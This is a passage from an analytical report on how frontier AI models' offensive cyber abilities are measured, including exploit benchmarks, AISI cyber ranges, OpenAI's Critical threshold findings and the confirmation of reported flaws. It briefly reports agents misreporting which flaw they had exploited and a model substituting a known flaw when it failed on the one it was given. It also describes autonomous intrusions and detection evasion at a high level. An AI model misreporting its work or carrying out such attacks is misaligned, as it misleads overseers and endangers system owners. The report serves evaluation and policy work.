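| May 2026, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% (120 of 898) |
| May 2026, Wang and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% (157 of 898) |
| June 2026, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June 2026, OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| November 2026, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% |
| November 2026, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
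| November 2026, OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

The scores from different dates are inconsistent. GPT-5.5's June score is almost twice its May score. If OpenAI had counted every captured flag, the May score would rise to 23.4%, close to the June one, but a longer time limit could also explain the difference. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). Yet GPT-5.6-Cyber's November score is seven points below GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score. OpenAI must have changed something about the test, such as the time limit, the defences or the selection of tasks.

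The three November scores are therefore safer to compare with one another than with earlier ones. The two articles reporting them, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, don't mention a time limit, a number of attempts or whether the defences were on. Anyone using the scores to judge whether a threshold has been crossed would first need those details from OpenAI.

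The six-point gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra may also reflect how often each model refuses tasks as much as how skilled it is. In RemoteExploitBench, another test of exploit building, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra had the permissions OpenAI gives approved defenders under Daybreak Blue, one tier of its vetted-access programme. Scoring those refusals as zero would mislead readers about what Astra can do.

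Developers also test models by having experts try them on current browsers and operating systems, which requires more judgement than a score.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether a model can link the stages of an intrusion. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The model begins with access to the network, roughly where the wholesaler's attacker is after taking over the clerk's computer. Evaluators give it a standard set of security tools and a simple program that lets it run a command, read the result and choose the next one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and finally copying sensitive data from a protected database. AISI also counts the steps the model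 completes, so even a failed attempt shows how far it got.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The table combines AISI's results with the counts that Anterola and colleagues collected. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible with each count. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the token budget limits how much the model can read and write during an attempt.

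| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 million | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100 million | about 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 3–56% or 7–65% |
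| Mythos Preview, April version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | not given | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The average number of steps shows progress that the last two columns don't. Neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-4o completed the attack, but Opus 4.6 got halfway through on average, while GPT-4o barely began. However, a model can get through 22 easy steps and then stop at a hard one, so an average of 22 doesn't mean it is two-thirds of the way to a working attack.

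Results depend heavily on the token budget. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when evaluators raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. These gains were presumably in steps completed, since no model had finished the range before Mythos Preview. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it to improve further with a larger budget. A model that fails at 100 million tokens may therefore succeed at 300 million, which a determined attacker could pay for.

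AISI's range is also easier to attack than many real networks. Nobody watches it for intruders, it lacks common defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so a noisy attack that a real security team would stop within minutes can succeed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself after someone had given it access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The wholesaler has no security team, so the lack of defenders in the range hardly weakens the result for firms like it.

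### What ten attempts can establish

Published accounts differ on how often Mythos Preview finished the range because they describe different versions of the model. AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts in April. It then received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training), which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anterola and colleagues pair the newer version's 6 completions with an average of 22 steps, which AISI measured on the April version.

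AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, report 2 of 10. A different batch of attempts or a slightly different version could explain the discrepancy, but a difference of one success is far too small to be statistically significant.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, as the intervals in the table show. These are exact, or Clopper–Pearson, intervals. The lower end is the success rate at which a model would get at least this many successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get at most this many only 2.5% of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the same count could come from a model that rarely succeeds or from one that succeeds in most attempts.

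Even the doubling from 3 to 6 could be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview had about a 45% chance of success on each attempt, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. AISI has better evidence that the newer version is stronger. That version completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site, and the April version had got stuck in the site's office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

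Success rates estimated from failures alone are just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5%, based on 0 successes in 10 attempts. But a model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 11% of such tests. The upper end of the confidence interval would fall below 5% only after 72 consecutive failures.

### A proposed trigger for safeguards

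Anterola and colleagues propose that companies adopt a common minimum threshold based on The Last Ones. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks was "distinguishable from zero" in tests with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed harness and a number of attempts chosen in advance. The rate meets this standard when the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero, a condition meant to keep a single lucky result from triggering the requirement.

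This test doesn't filter out lucky results, because one success always satisfies it. If a model succeeds once in *n* attempts, the lower end of the interval is the rate *p* at which the chance of at least one success is 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

With one success, the lower end of the interval is above zero however many attempts are made. It is about 0.25% with 10 attempts and about 0.0025% with 1,000. With no successes, it is exactly zero. The rule therefore gives the same result as checking for at least one success.

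A threshold of one success is defensible. A model that can't complete the attack will never succeed, so one genuine success proves that the ability exists. Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no rule because a limit such as 5% would invite arguments about why it wasn't 4% or 6%. Their rule would be clearer if it said that one verified complete attack is enough.

The rule's weakness is that its result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A far more dangerous model, with a rate of 10%, has a 35% chance of not triggering it in 10 attempts. Fixing the number of attempts in advance stops a developer from ending the test early while there are still no successes, but the developer could still choose a small number, so the common threshold would have to specify it.

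To filter out rare successes, a rule would have to compare the lower end of the confidence interval with a rate above zero, such as 5%. With 10 attempts, a model would then need 3 successes to set off the trigger. GPT-5.5 would do so by AISI's count but not by the count Anterola and colleagues give. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail to set off the trigger about two times in three. With 40 attempts, it would need 6 successes and would set off the trigger about 84% of the time. The strictest sensible rule is probably to apply safeguards after the first success and then run more attempts to estimate the rate.

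Anterola and colleagues describe this trigger as the lowest of several, with higher ones for models that discover flaws on their own and models that break into hardened networks. The strongest models had already passed the lowest trigger when the proposal appeared, so it can now only distinguish among weaker models.

### A harder range

AISI expected in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models, so it built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate office, management and research networks and software that automatically detects attacks on individual machines. AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it. The model gets a computer with security tools, but no password for the company's systems, and must gain administrative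 control of the research network.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model in the test, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 74–100%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt that it completed, typically in 42.6 hours for $429. Leaving out the attempts that it did not complete would inflate its success rate if they were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

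AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. In April, Mythos Preview finished a weakly defended network 3 times in 10 with a budget of 100 million tokens. Eight months later, another developer's model broke into a much better defended network every time, typically using fewer tokens. The models also ran their own experiments and built or repaired tools when the available ones failed, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

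AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is fair as a description of the models, but the results are not a floor for how the models would do against the network as designed, because the simulated version was weaker than AISI intended. A router misconfiguration let the models skip a stage by reaching protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI also had to turn off a Windows protection that did not work properly in the simulation.

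Zero Energy still has no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

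### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also tracks progress over time by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. It defines the length of each task in its set of narrow exercises as the time a human expert would need. Experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

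In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revised rate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, rather than nearly threefold.

The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI also calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's measurements of general software work. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's own two estimates predicted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

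AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had started a faster trend, because its tasks were too short. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit on tokens. AISI cannot calculate the task length at which a model begins to fail if the model almost never fails. The trend is good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but a poor basis for predicting when a model will be able to do a month's work.

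### The tester's choices

The same model can get very different results depending on how evaluators set up the test, starting with whether they leave the safeguards on. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's standard filters, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit. Without them, the model solved 120 tasks. The filtered result shows what an ordinary customer can do, while the unfiltered result is closer to what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Evaluators need the unfiltered test to judge whether a model has reached an ability threshold, but reporting its result as what any subscriber can do overstates the danger.

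With the filters switched off, a model may still refuse because it was trained to, as GPT-5.4 did 36 times in the same study. Other models gave up early after deciding, rightly or wrongly, that a flaw was not exploitable. To measure ability, evaluators have to read the records of failed attempts and identify which failed for lack of skill.

Evaluators also choose the model's tools and instructions. AISI uses a simple setup for its time horizons so that it can compare models from different years, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Wang and colleagues gave their models no specialised tools for analysing vulnerabilities, but they gave only Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions, which may have helped its ranking. A developer that spends months adapting its tools to one benchmark can get a score that overstates how well its model would do on unfamiliar software.

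Time and token budgets affect the strongest models most. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, a fortieth of the budget on The Last Ones. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half-hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, when the standard test ended, and had not levelled off after six hours. A short test therefore understates the gap between an average model and a dangerous one. A very large budget can overstate the danger if no attacker would spend that much on the target, but a typical attack on Zero Energy costs $168, which would deter few criminals.

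A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how evaluators count them. Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of its medium and hard short challenges "at least once". If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. That figure is appropriate for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again. If the first failure would alert the security team, 83% is far too high and the average success rate is more informative.

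Outside testers can check a developer's figures, but their scores should be read with the same care. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, lists 19 of 197 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's score rose from about 10% to 15% between the two reports, at least partly because the set of challenges had changed.

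In nearly all these tests the model works alone, whereas a criminal could direct it to a promising target or correct it when it gets stuck. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to the tests. Defenders would probably lower the scores and human guidance would probably raise them, so a test that adds only one would still leave out part of a real attack.

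## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no test score at which a model becomes High or Critical. People at the company have to judge from the test results whether the model has the ability the threshold describes. Repeated failures can't fully rule out an ability that a single verified success would prove, so a developer has to decide how much doubt to accept and what to do while it remains.

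### Three standards of proof

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cyber capability as a precaution. It applied the safeguards for High without claiming to have shown that the model had the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company did the same a month later for a general-purpose model, for the first time. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still described the company as "treating" three new models as High. By 7 August, OpenAI was describing one of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed" at High. OpenAI may have had firmer evidence by then, or it may simply have stopped mentioning the precaution. Either way, a precautionary High is only weak evidence of what a model can do.

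OpenAI applied a different rule on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Based on early results, it paused some work and tightened security, and it kept testing to find out whether the model had reached that level. On 1 September it applied the most demanding rule and declared that Astra had reached Critical. It declared the same of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The second declaration needed little new evidence because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained further to find and exploit flaws.

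News reports can describe a model as having crossed a threshold before its developer does. Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Astra on 10 August as having "reached critical hacking abilities", three weeks before OpenAI made that claim.

The case for acting on "cannot rule out" is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that pausing costs *C*, and that carrying on without extra protection would cause an average loss of *L* if the model really is Critical. If *p* is the probability that it is, pausing is worthwhile when

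*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If a pause costs $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss (both figures are invented), the developer should pause once the probability of that loss exceeds 1%. A developer that waited until it was 90% sure would be accepting a risk ninety times as high.

The same reasoning explains why a developer might be quicker to presume High than Critical. A mistaken High rating mostly means that some customers have requests refused, while a mistaken Critical rating can stop training.

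The "cannot rule out" standard sets no minimum for the evidence needed to meet it. Taken literally, it is always met, because no developer can rule out a capability completely, and those with poor tests can rule out the least. Saturated tests make this worse, and OpenAI has retired the two automated tests it used to assess High because they were saturated. The standard would be easier to check if developers stated in advance what result would rule a level out, such as five failed attempts on a current browser at 100 hours each. In August, OpenAI said only that Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical.

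### Astra, from suspicion to finding

In early August, OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra indicated significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. The company reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day, without scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model.

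The benchmark results that followed were strong but partly suspect. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be due in part to published accounts of old flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. This was one reason OpenAI tested the model on fresh flaws, and on current software in which nobody had pointed out a flaw.

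For the tests on current software, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and working copies of the target, and common research tools. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. The experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra therefore had less human help than a model gets in ordinary AI-assisted security work, where a person usually steers it away from dead ends.

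The browser test took 41 hours. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the layer that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some protections that ordinary users have, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, opening a web page file in the browser was enough for the attack to run commands on the victim's computer.

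In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI's two accounts differ on how. The announcement of 1 September describes Astra combining multiple vulnerabilities, while the system card, published two days later, describes it finding several but using one. A reviewer would want to know which happened, because chaining several flaws to get past a hardened system is better evidence of the model's skill than using a single flaw, where success partly reflects the flaw itself.

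OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after the first announcement. By then it had restarted its largest planned training run under the new security rules, and in the same post it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The declaration therefore delayed very little. OpenAI had made the more disruptive decisions in August, while it was still unsure, which is the right order if the aim is to be protected while the evidence comes in. But the declaration doesn't show whether OpenAI would make such a finding when doing so would disrupt its plans.

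### Which clause the results support

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or if it can carry out novel attacks when given a general goal. OpenAI quoted both criteria when it found that Astra had reached Critical, but did not say which one Astra had met.

The expert-led tests were designed with the exploit clause in mind, and they fit most of its wording. The flaws were unknown, the targets were real and hardened, and people did not guide the research. It is less clear whether the tests fit the word "many", because OpenAI describes results for only one browser and one operating system. It says its targets included these two, so there may have been others, and it doesn't report how many attempts failed.

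Other tests cover a wider range of targets, but those targets are less well protected. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 software components similar to ones in OpenAI's own systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days. But in OpenAI's own systems, further layers of protection surround these components.

Irregular found that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases. Astra found one flaw, in a widely used open-source database, that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. But in the browser exploit it describes, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit would not by itself have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful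 attack on a "fully hardened" target.

This appears to conflict with OpenAI's own browser result. Irregular gave the model no access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI gave it web access, dozens of subagents and more than a day and a half. Irregular may also define "fully hardened" more strictly. Outsiders can't resolve the conflict because OpenAI has withheld the browser's name to protect people who have not yet received a fix.

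The evidence for the operations clause was weaker in September. In Irregular's tests of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. But its success rate at evading detection was 52%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and the published results don't show whether any of its strategies were novel. Stronger evidence came three months later, when AISI reported that Astra had taken over the institute's defended simulated network in every completed attempt.

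So the 1 September finding is reasonable if "many hardened systems" can mean a browser, an operating system and various less protected programs. If it means a long list of fully hardened targets, the assessment should have stayed at "cannot rule out" for longer.

A list of the flaws a model has found isn't enough to determine whether it is High or Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber, released in August, as High. Yet by then the company had used it to find over 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges, at least five flaws in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database, according to The Hacker News (2026). That looks much like the evidence for Astra. The difference may be how much people guided the work. The Critical threshold depends on this, but it can't be determined from a list of flaws.

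### The evidence on Mythos Preview

Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, so it decided to restrict the model based on the evidence, without a formal finding that a threshold had been crossed. In the best-known result, Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two.

The comparison is strong evidence of a jump in skill but much weaker evidence of danger to Firefox users. Several exploits can use the same flaw, so the 181 exploits did not come from 181 separate flaws in Firefox. Anthropic had also tested the exploits against only one layer of the browser's defences.

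Anthropic's technical report describes other exploits that went further, and one of these can matter more than dozens that stop at the first layer of defence. Anthropic says the model combined four flaws into a browser attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also wrote an exploit that let an attacker on another machine run code through the file-sharing server in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers.

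In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that the public has seen only "a highlight reel". They accept that the successes are impressive but point out that Anthropic did not reveal how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of the model's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them. This shows that the model can usually judge how serious a flaw is, but not how many false alarms people had to discard first. A model that produces ten false alarms for every real flaw still needs a skilled person to sort them, which makes it less useful to an unskilled attacker.

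Schneier and Lie also mention that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If so, those examples are poor evidence that Mythos Preview could do something new. The gap between 181 and two is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same browser.

### From 2,308 leads to 948 exploits

OpenAI's work on Linux answers part of the complaint about false alarms, because the company published how many findings remained after each stage. Agents running on the model that became GPT-6 Cyber first selected about 7% of the Linux kernel, the security-relevant parts that ordinary users can reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the later stages as follows.

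| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws reported | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents could trigger in an isolated test machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits giving full control of the machine | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents failed to trigger 584 of the reported flaws, about a quarter. Some of these may be real flaws that are hard to trigger. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes only 3% of these failures to mistakes in the model's analysis. The false-alarm rate is therefore somewhere between 1% and 25% of all reports, low enough that an attacker could test every report.

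The agents tried to exploit only the most promising flaws, and OpenAI merged exploits that relied on the same flaw to arrive at 948. Because 948 and 1,724 count different things, their ratio of 55% is not a success rate.

The agents' own reports also needed checking. In an early run they claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agents had gained full control through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. The 20 exploits worked, so the mistake affected the count of flaws more than the evidence of the agents' skill.

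According to this account, people designed the process, corrected it after the early run and reviewed the results at the end. The agents did the searching, testing and exploit writing. That comes close to "without human intervention", though a critic could object that designing the process was itself expert help.

GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits with the same tool in July. GPT-6 Cyber produced almost six times as many, but OpenAI also spent more on the run, $1.21 million against about $514,000, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. Per dollar, the newer model produced about 2.4 times as many exploits, which is still a large improvement in three months but much smaller than the increase in the total.

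### What a count leaves out

All 948 Linux exploits require the attacker to already be able to run programs on the machine. In the wholesaler's case, they would help someone who had taken over the clerk's computer and wanted an administrator's rights, but they would not help anyone break in through the remote-access program. An attacker needs only one exploit to gain full control of a machine, so the 948th adds almost no danger until defenders have fixed the other 947.

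OpenAI replies that prior access is common. It argues that when a well-resourced attacker has an account with few rights on a system without the latest fixes, that should now count as full control. This seems right for shared servers, where many strangers have accounts. The argument matters less for a single-user laptop, where an intruder can often read the user's files without becoming an administrator.

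Flaws that can be exploited remotely are rarer in the published lists, and more alarming. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber, with other models, to show how a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program, could let an attacker run code remotely in some applications. That flaw would count the same in a headline total as any one of the 948.

Adding up what the flaws are worth in money is as misleading as counting them. OpenAI compared its Linux exploits with the prizes at hacking contests and calculated a hypothetical value of between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. Buyers do pay more for dangerous exploits, but no contest would pay the full price for hundreds of similar ones.

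The strength of the evidence also depends on the target's defences. OpenAI ran its Linux exploits against a common version of the system with the standard protections switched on, which makes them better evidence than the Mythos Preview exploits for Firefox. For Astra's browser attack, OpenAI reported both the success on the weaker copy and the 12 extra hours on the official release. If it had stopped at 29 hours, the result would have supported a claim about hardened software that OpenAI hadn't tested.

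Counts of flaws are also higher for the software that models know best. Schneier and Lie expect models to be strongest on popular open-source programs, such as Firefox and Linux, and weaker on industrial controls or medical devices. If they are right, finding hundreds of flaws in Linux doesn't show that a model could break into a power plant. One test does give some evidence that a model could carry out part of such an attack. Dragos, a company that protects industrial sites, tested one of OpenAI's less restricted models on a simulated power plant. Help Net Security reports that the model, with almost no guidance, found two zero-days in software that manages the settings of protective equipment. The report doesn't identify the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

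### Fixes as confirmation

Most of these figures come from companies that benefit from having an impressive model. TechRadar compares OpenAI's Linux report to "guerilla marketing". The details needed to check such reports are often secret, with good reason, because publishing an exploit for an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But this means outsiders have to take the most serious findings on trust.

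Software maintainers can offer some confirmation of reported flaws. They know the software, see the private reports, and have no obvious reason to exaggerate flaws in their own product. Some of the evidence has more of this confirmation than the rest.

| Finding | Who reported it | Confirmation from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview: 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | Anthropic | OpenBSD has fixed it |
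| Mythos Preview: 181 Firefox exploits | Anthropic | The count is Anthropic's own |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber: flaw in Chrome's V8 | OpenAI | Google fixed it in July |
| Astra: browser and operating-system attacks | OpenAI | OpenAI reported the flaws to maintainers but has not named the products |
| Astra: 86 of 226 challenges on real systems | An outside testing company working with OpenAI | The testers ran the challenges themselves |
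| GPT-6 Cyber: 81 Firefox flaws | OpenAI | Mozilla rated all 81 high severity and has fixed many |
| GPT-6 Cyber: exploits for 948 Linux flaws | OpenAI | Maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws when the analysis ended |

The Firefox result for GPT-6 Cyber is the best supported. Mozilla made the severity ratings itself and has fixed more than 60 of the findings, according to OpenAI. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* notes that Mozilla's security notice for Firefox 159, dated 27 October, credits OpenAI researchers with finding several flaws. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, publicly confirmed that the model had found serious flaws after several earlier models had searched the code. His confirmation matters most for the threshold because it shows that the model found flaws others had missed in well-protected software.

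The 61 Linux fixes are more ambiguous evidence. Maintainers had made them within the ten days that the scan and analysis took, and people were already reporting or discussing another 299 of the flaws in public. The total of 360 exactly matches the number left after subtracting OpenAI's 588 "previously unknown" flaws from 948, so other people seem to have found these 360 independently. Independent discovery is strong evidence that the flaws are real, but it also shows that nobody needed GPT-6 Cyber to find them. The other 588 are better evidence of a new ability, but outsiders have had less chance to check them.

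A fix shows that the maintainers thought the code was wrong, but not that the exploit works reliably or that the model built it without help. Maintainers also routinely fix harmless mistakes. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. He was talking about AI-related fixes in general and didn't endorse OpenAI's figures.

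Contests and reward schemes can test exploits directly. OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits for kernelCTF, a Google program that pays for working attacks on Linux. If Google accepts them, someone outside OpenAI will have confirmed that they work.

Fixes and prizes usually come weeks or months after the developer has to decide, so they are more useful for checking a finding later than for making it.

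### Who decides, and what a reviewer would need

At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. The system card describes this process for deciding whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but it attributes the finding that Astra is Critical only to "we". The group had a confidential report on the safeguards, and the public has seen a summary of it.

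The same company thus builds, tests and sells the model, and interprets the threshold. A Critical rating brings expensive safeguards and can delay a product, but it also advertises the model to security teams. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the company will always rate its models too low or always too high.

Schneier and Lie want independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers. Outside testing like Irregular's partly meets these demands, but Irregular worked with OpenAI. It also used its own targets and did not repeat OpenAI's browser test, which is the strongest evidence for the finding.

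To check that test, a reviewer would need the complete record of every attempt, including the failures, with every message a person sent to the model. The messages would show whether the experts kept their ideas to themselves. The reviewer would also need the exact browser version and a list of its active defences, and should run the exploit several times on a fresh machine. For the large counts, a random sample would be enough. If 60 randomly chosen exploits from the 948 for Linux all worked, the true share of working exploits would almost certainly be above 94%.

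None of this requires publishing a dangerous exploit. The reviewer can work under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each report. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the report's contents but stops matching if anyone changes them. Once a fix is available, the developer can release the report, and anyone can use the fingerprint to verify that it existed on the day of the decision.

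The reviewer would also need to know how OpenAI defines words such as "many" and "hardened" in its threshold. Without those definitions, two reviewers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether Astra is Critical.

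## Turning test results into expected harm

Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. This result is evidence of how likely the model is to succeed against a network that nobody was defending, but it isn't enough to estimate how much damage the model would do. Estimating that damage in money also requires assumptions about who would attack with the model, how often they would try, how often they would succeed against real targets and how much each success would cost.

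For each kind of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Total expected harm is the sum of the results for all kinds of attack. The harm that AI adds is the total with the model minus the total without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year on firms like the wholesaler. One attempt in ten succeeds and costs the victim $200,000. The table shows what happens if a new model changes one factor at a time, and then all of them at once.

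| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Harm per year | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the model | 10,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $200 million | – |
| More attempts | 20,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $400 million | $200 million |
| Better attempts | 10,000 | 15% | $200,000 | $300 million | $100 million |
| Costlier attacks | 10,000 | 10% | $250,000 | $250 million | $50 million |
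| All of these | 20,000 | 15% | $250,000 | $750 million | $550 million |

The increases from each change alone sum to $350 million, but the changes together add $550 million because the factors multiply. An analyst who studied each effect alone and added the results would underestimate the harm.

The second row assumes that the new attempts succeed as often as the old ones. If the new attempts came from beginners who succeeded only 2% of the time, they would add $40 million instead of $200 million.

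Benchmarks and cyber ranges provide evidence only about the chance of success, so evidence about the number of attempts has to come from real attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. The case suggests that one person can now attack many more targets, but it doesn't show how many other people would do the same.

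### Worms and elite exploits

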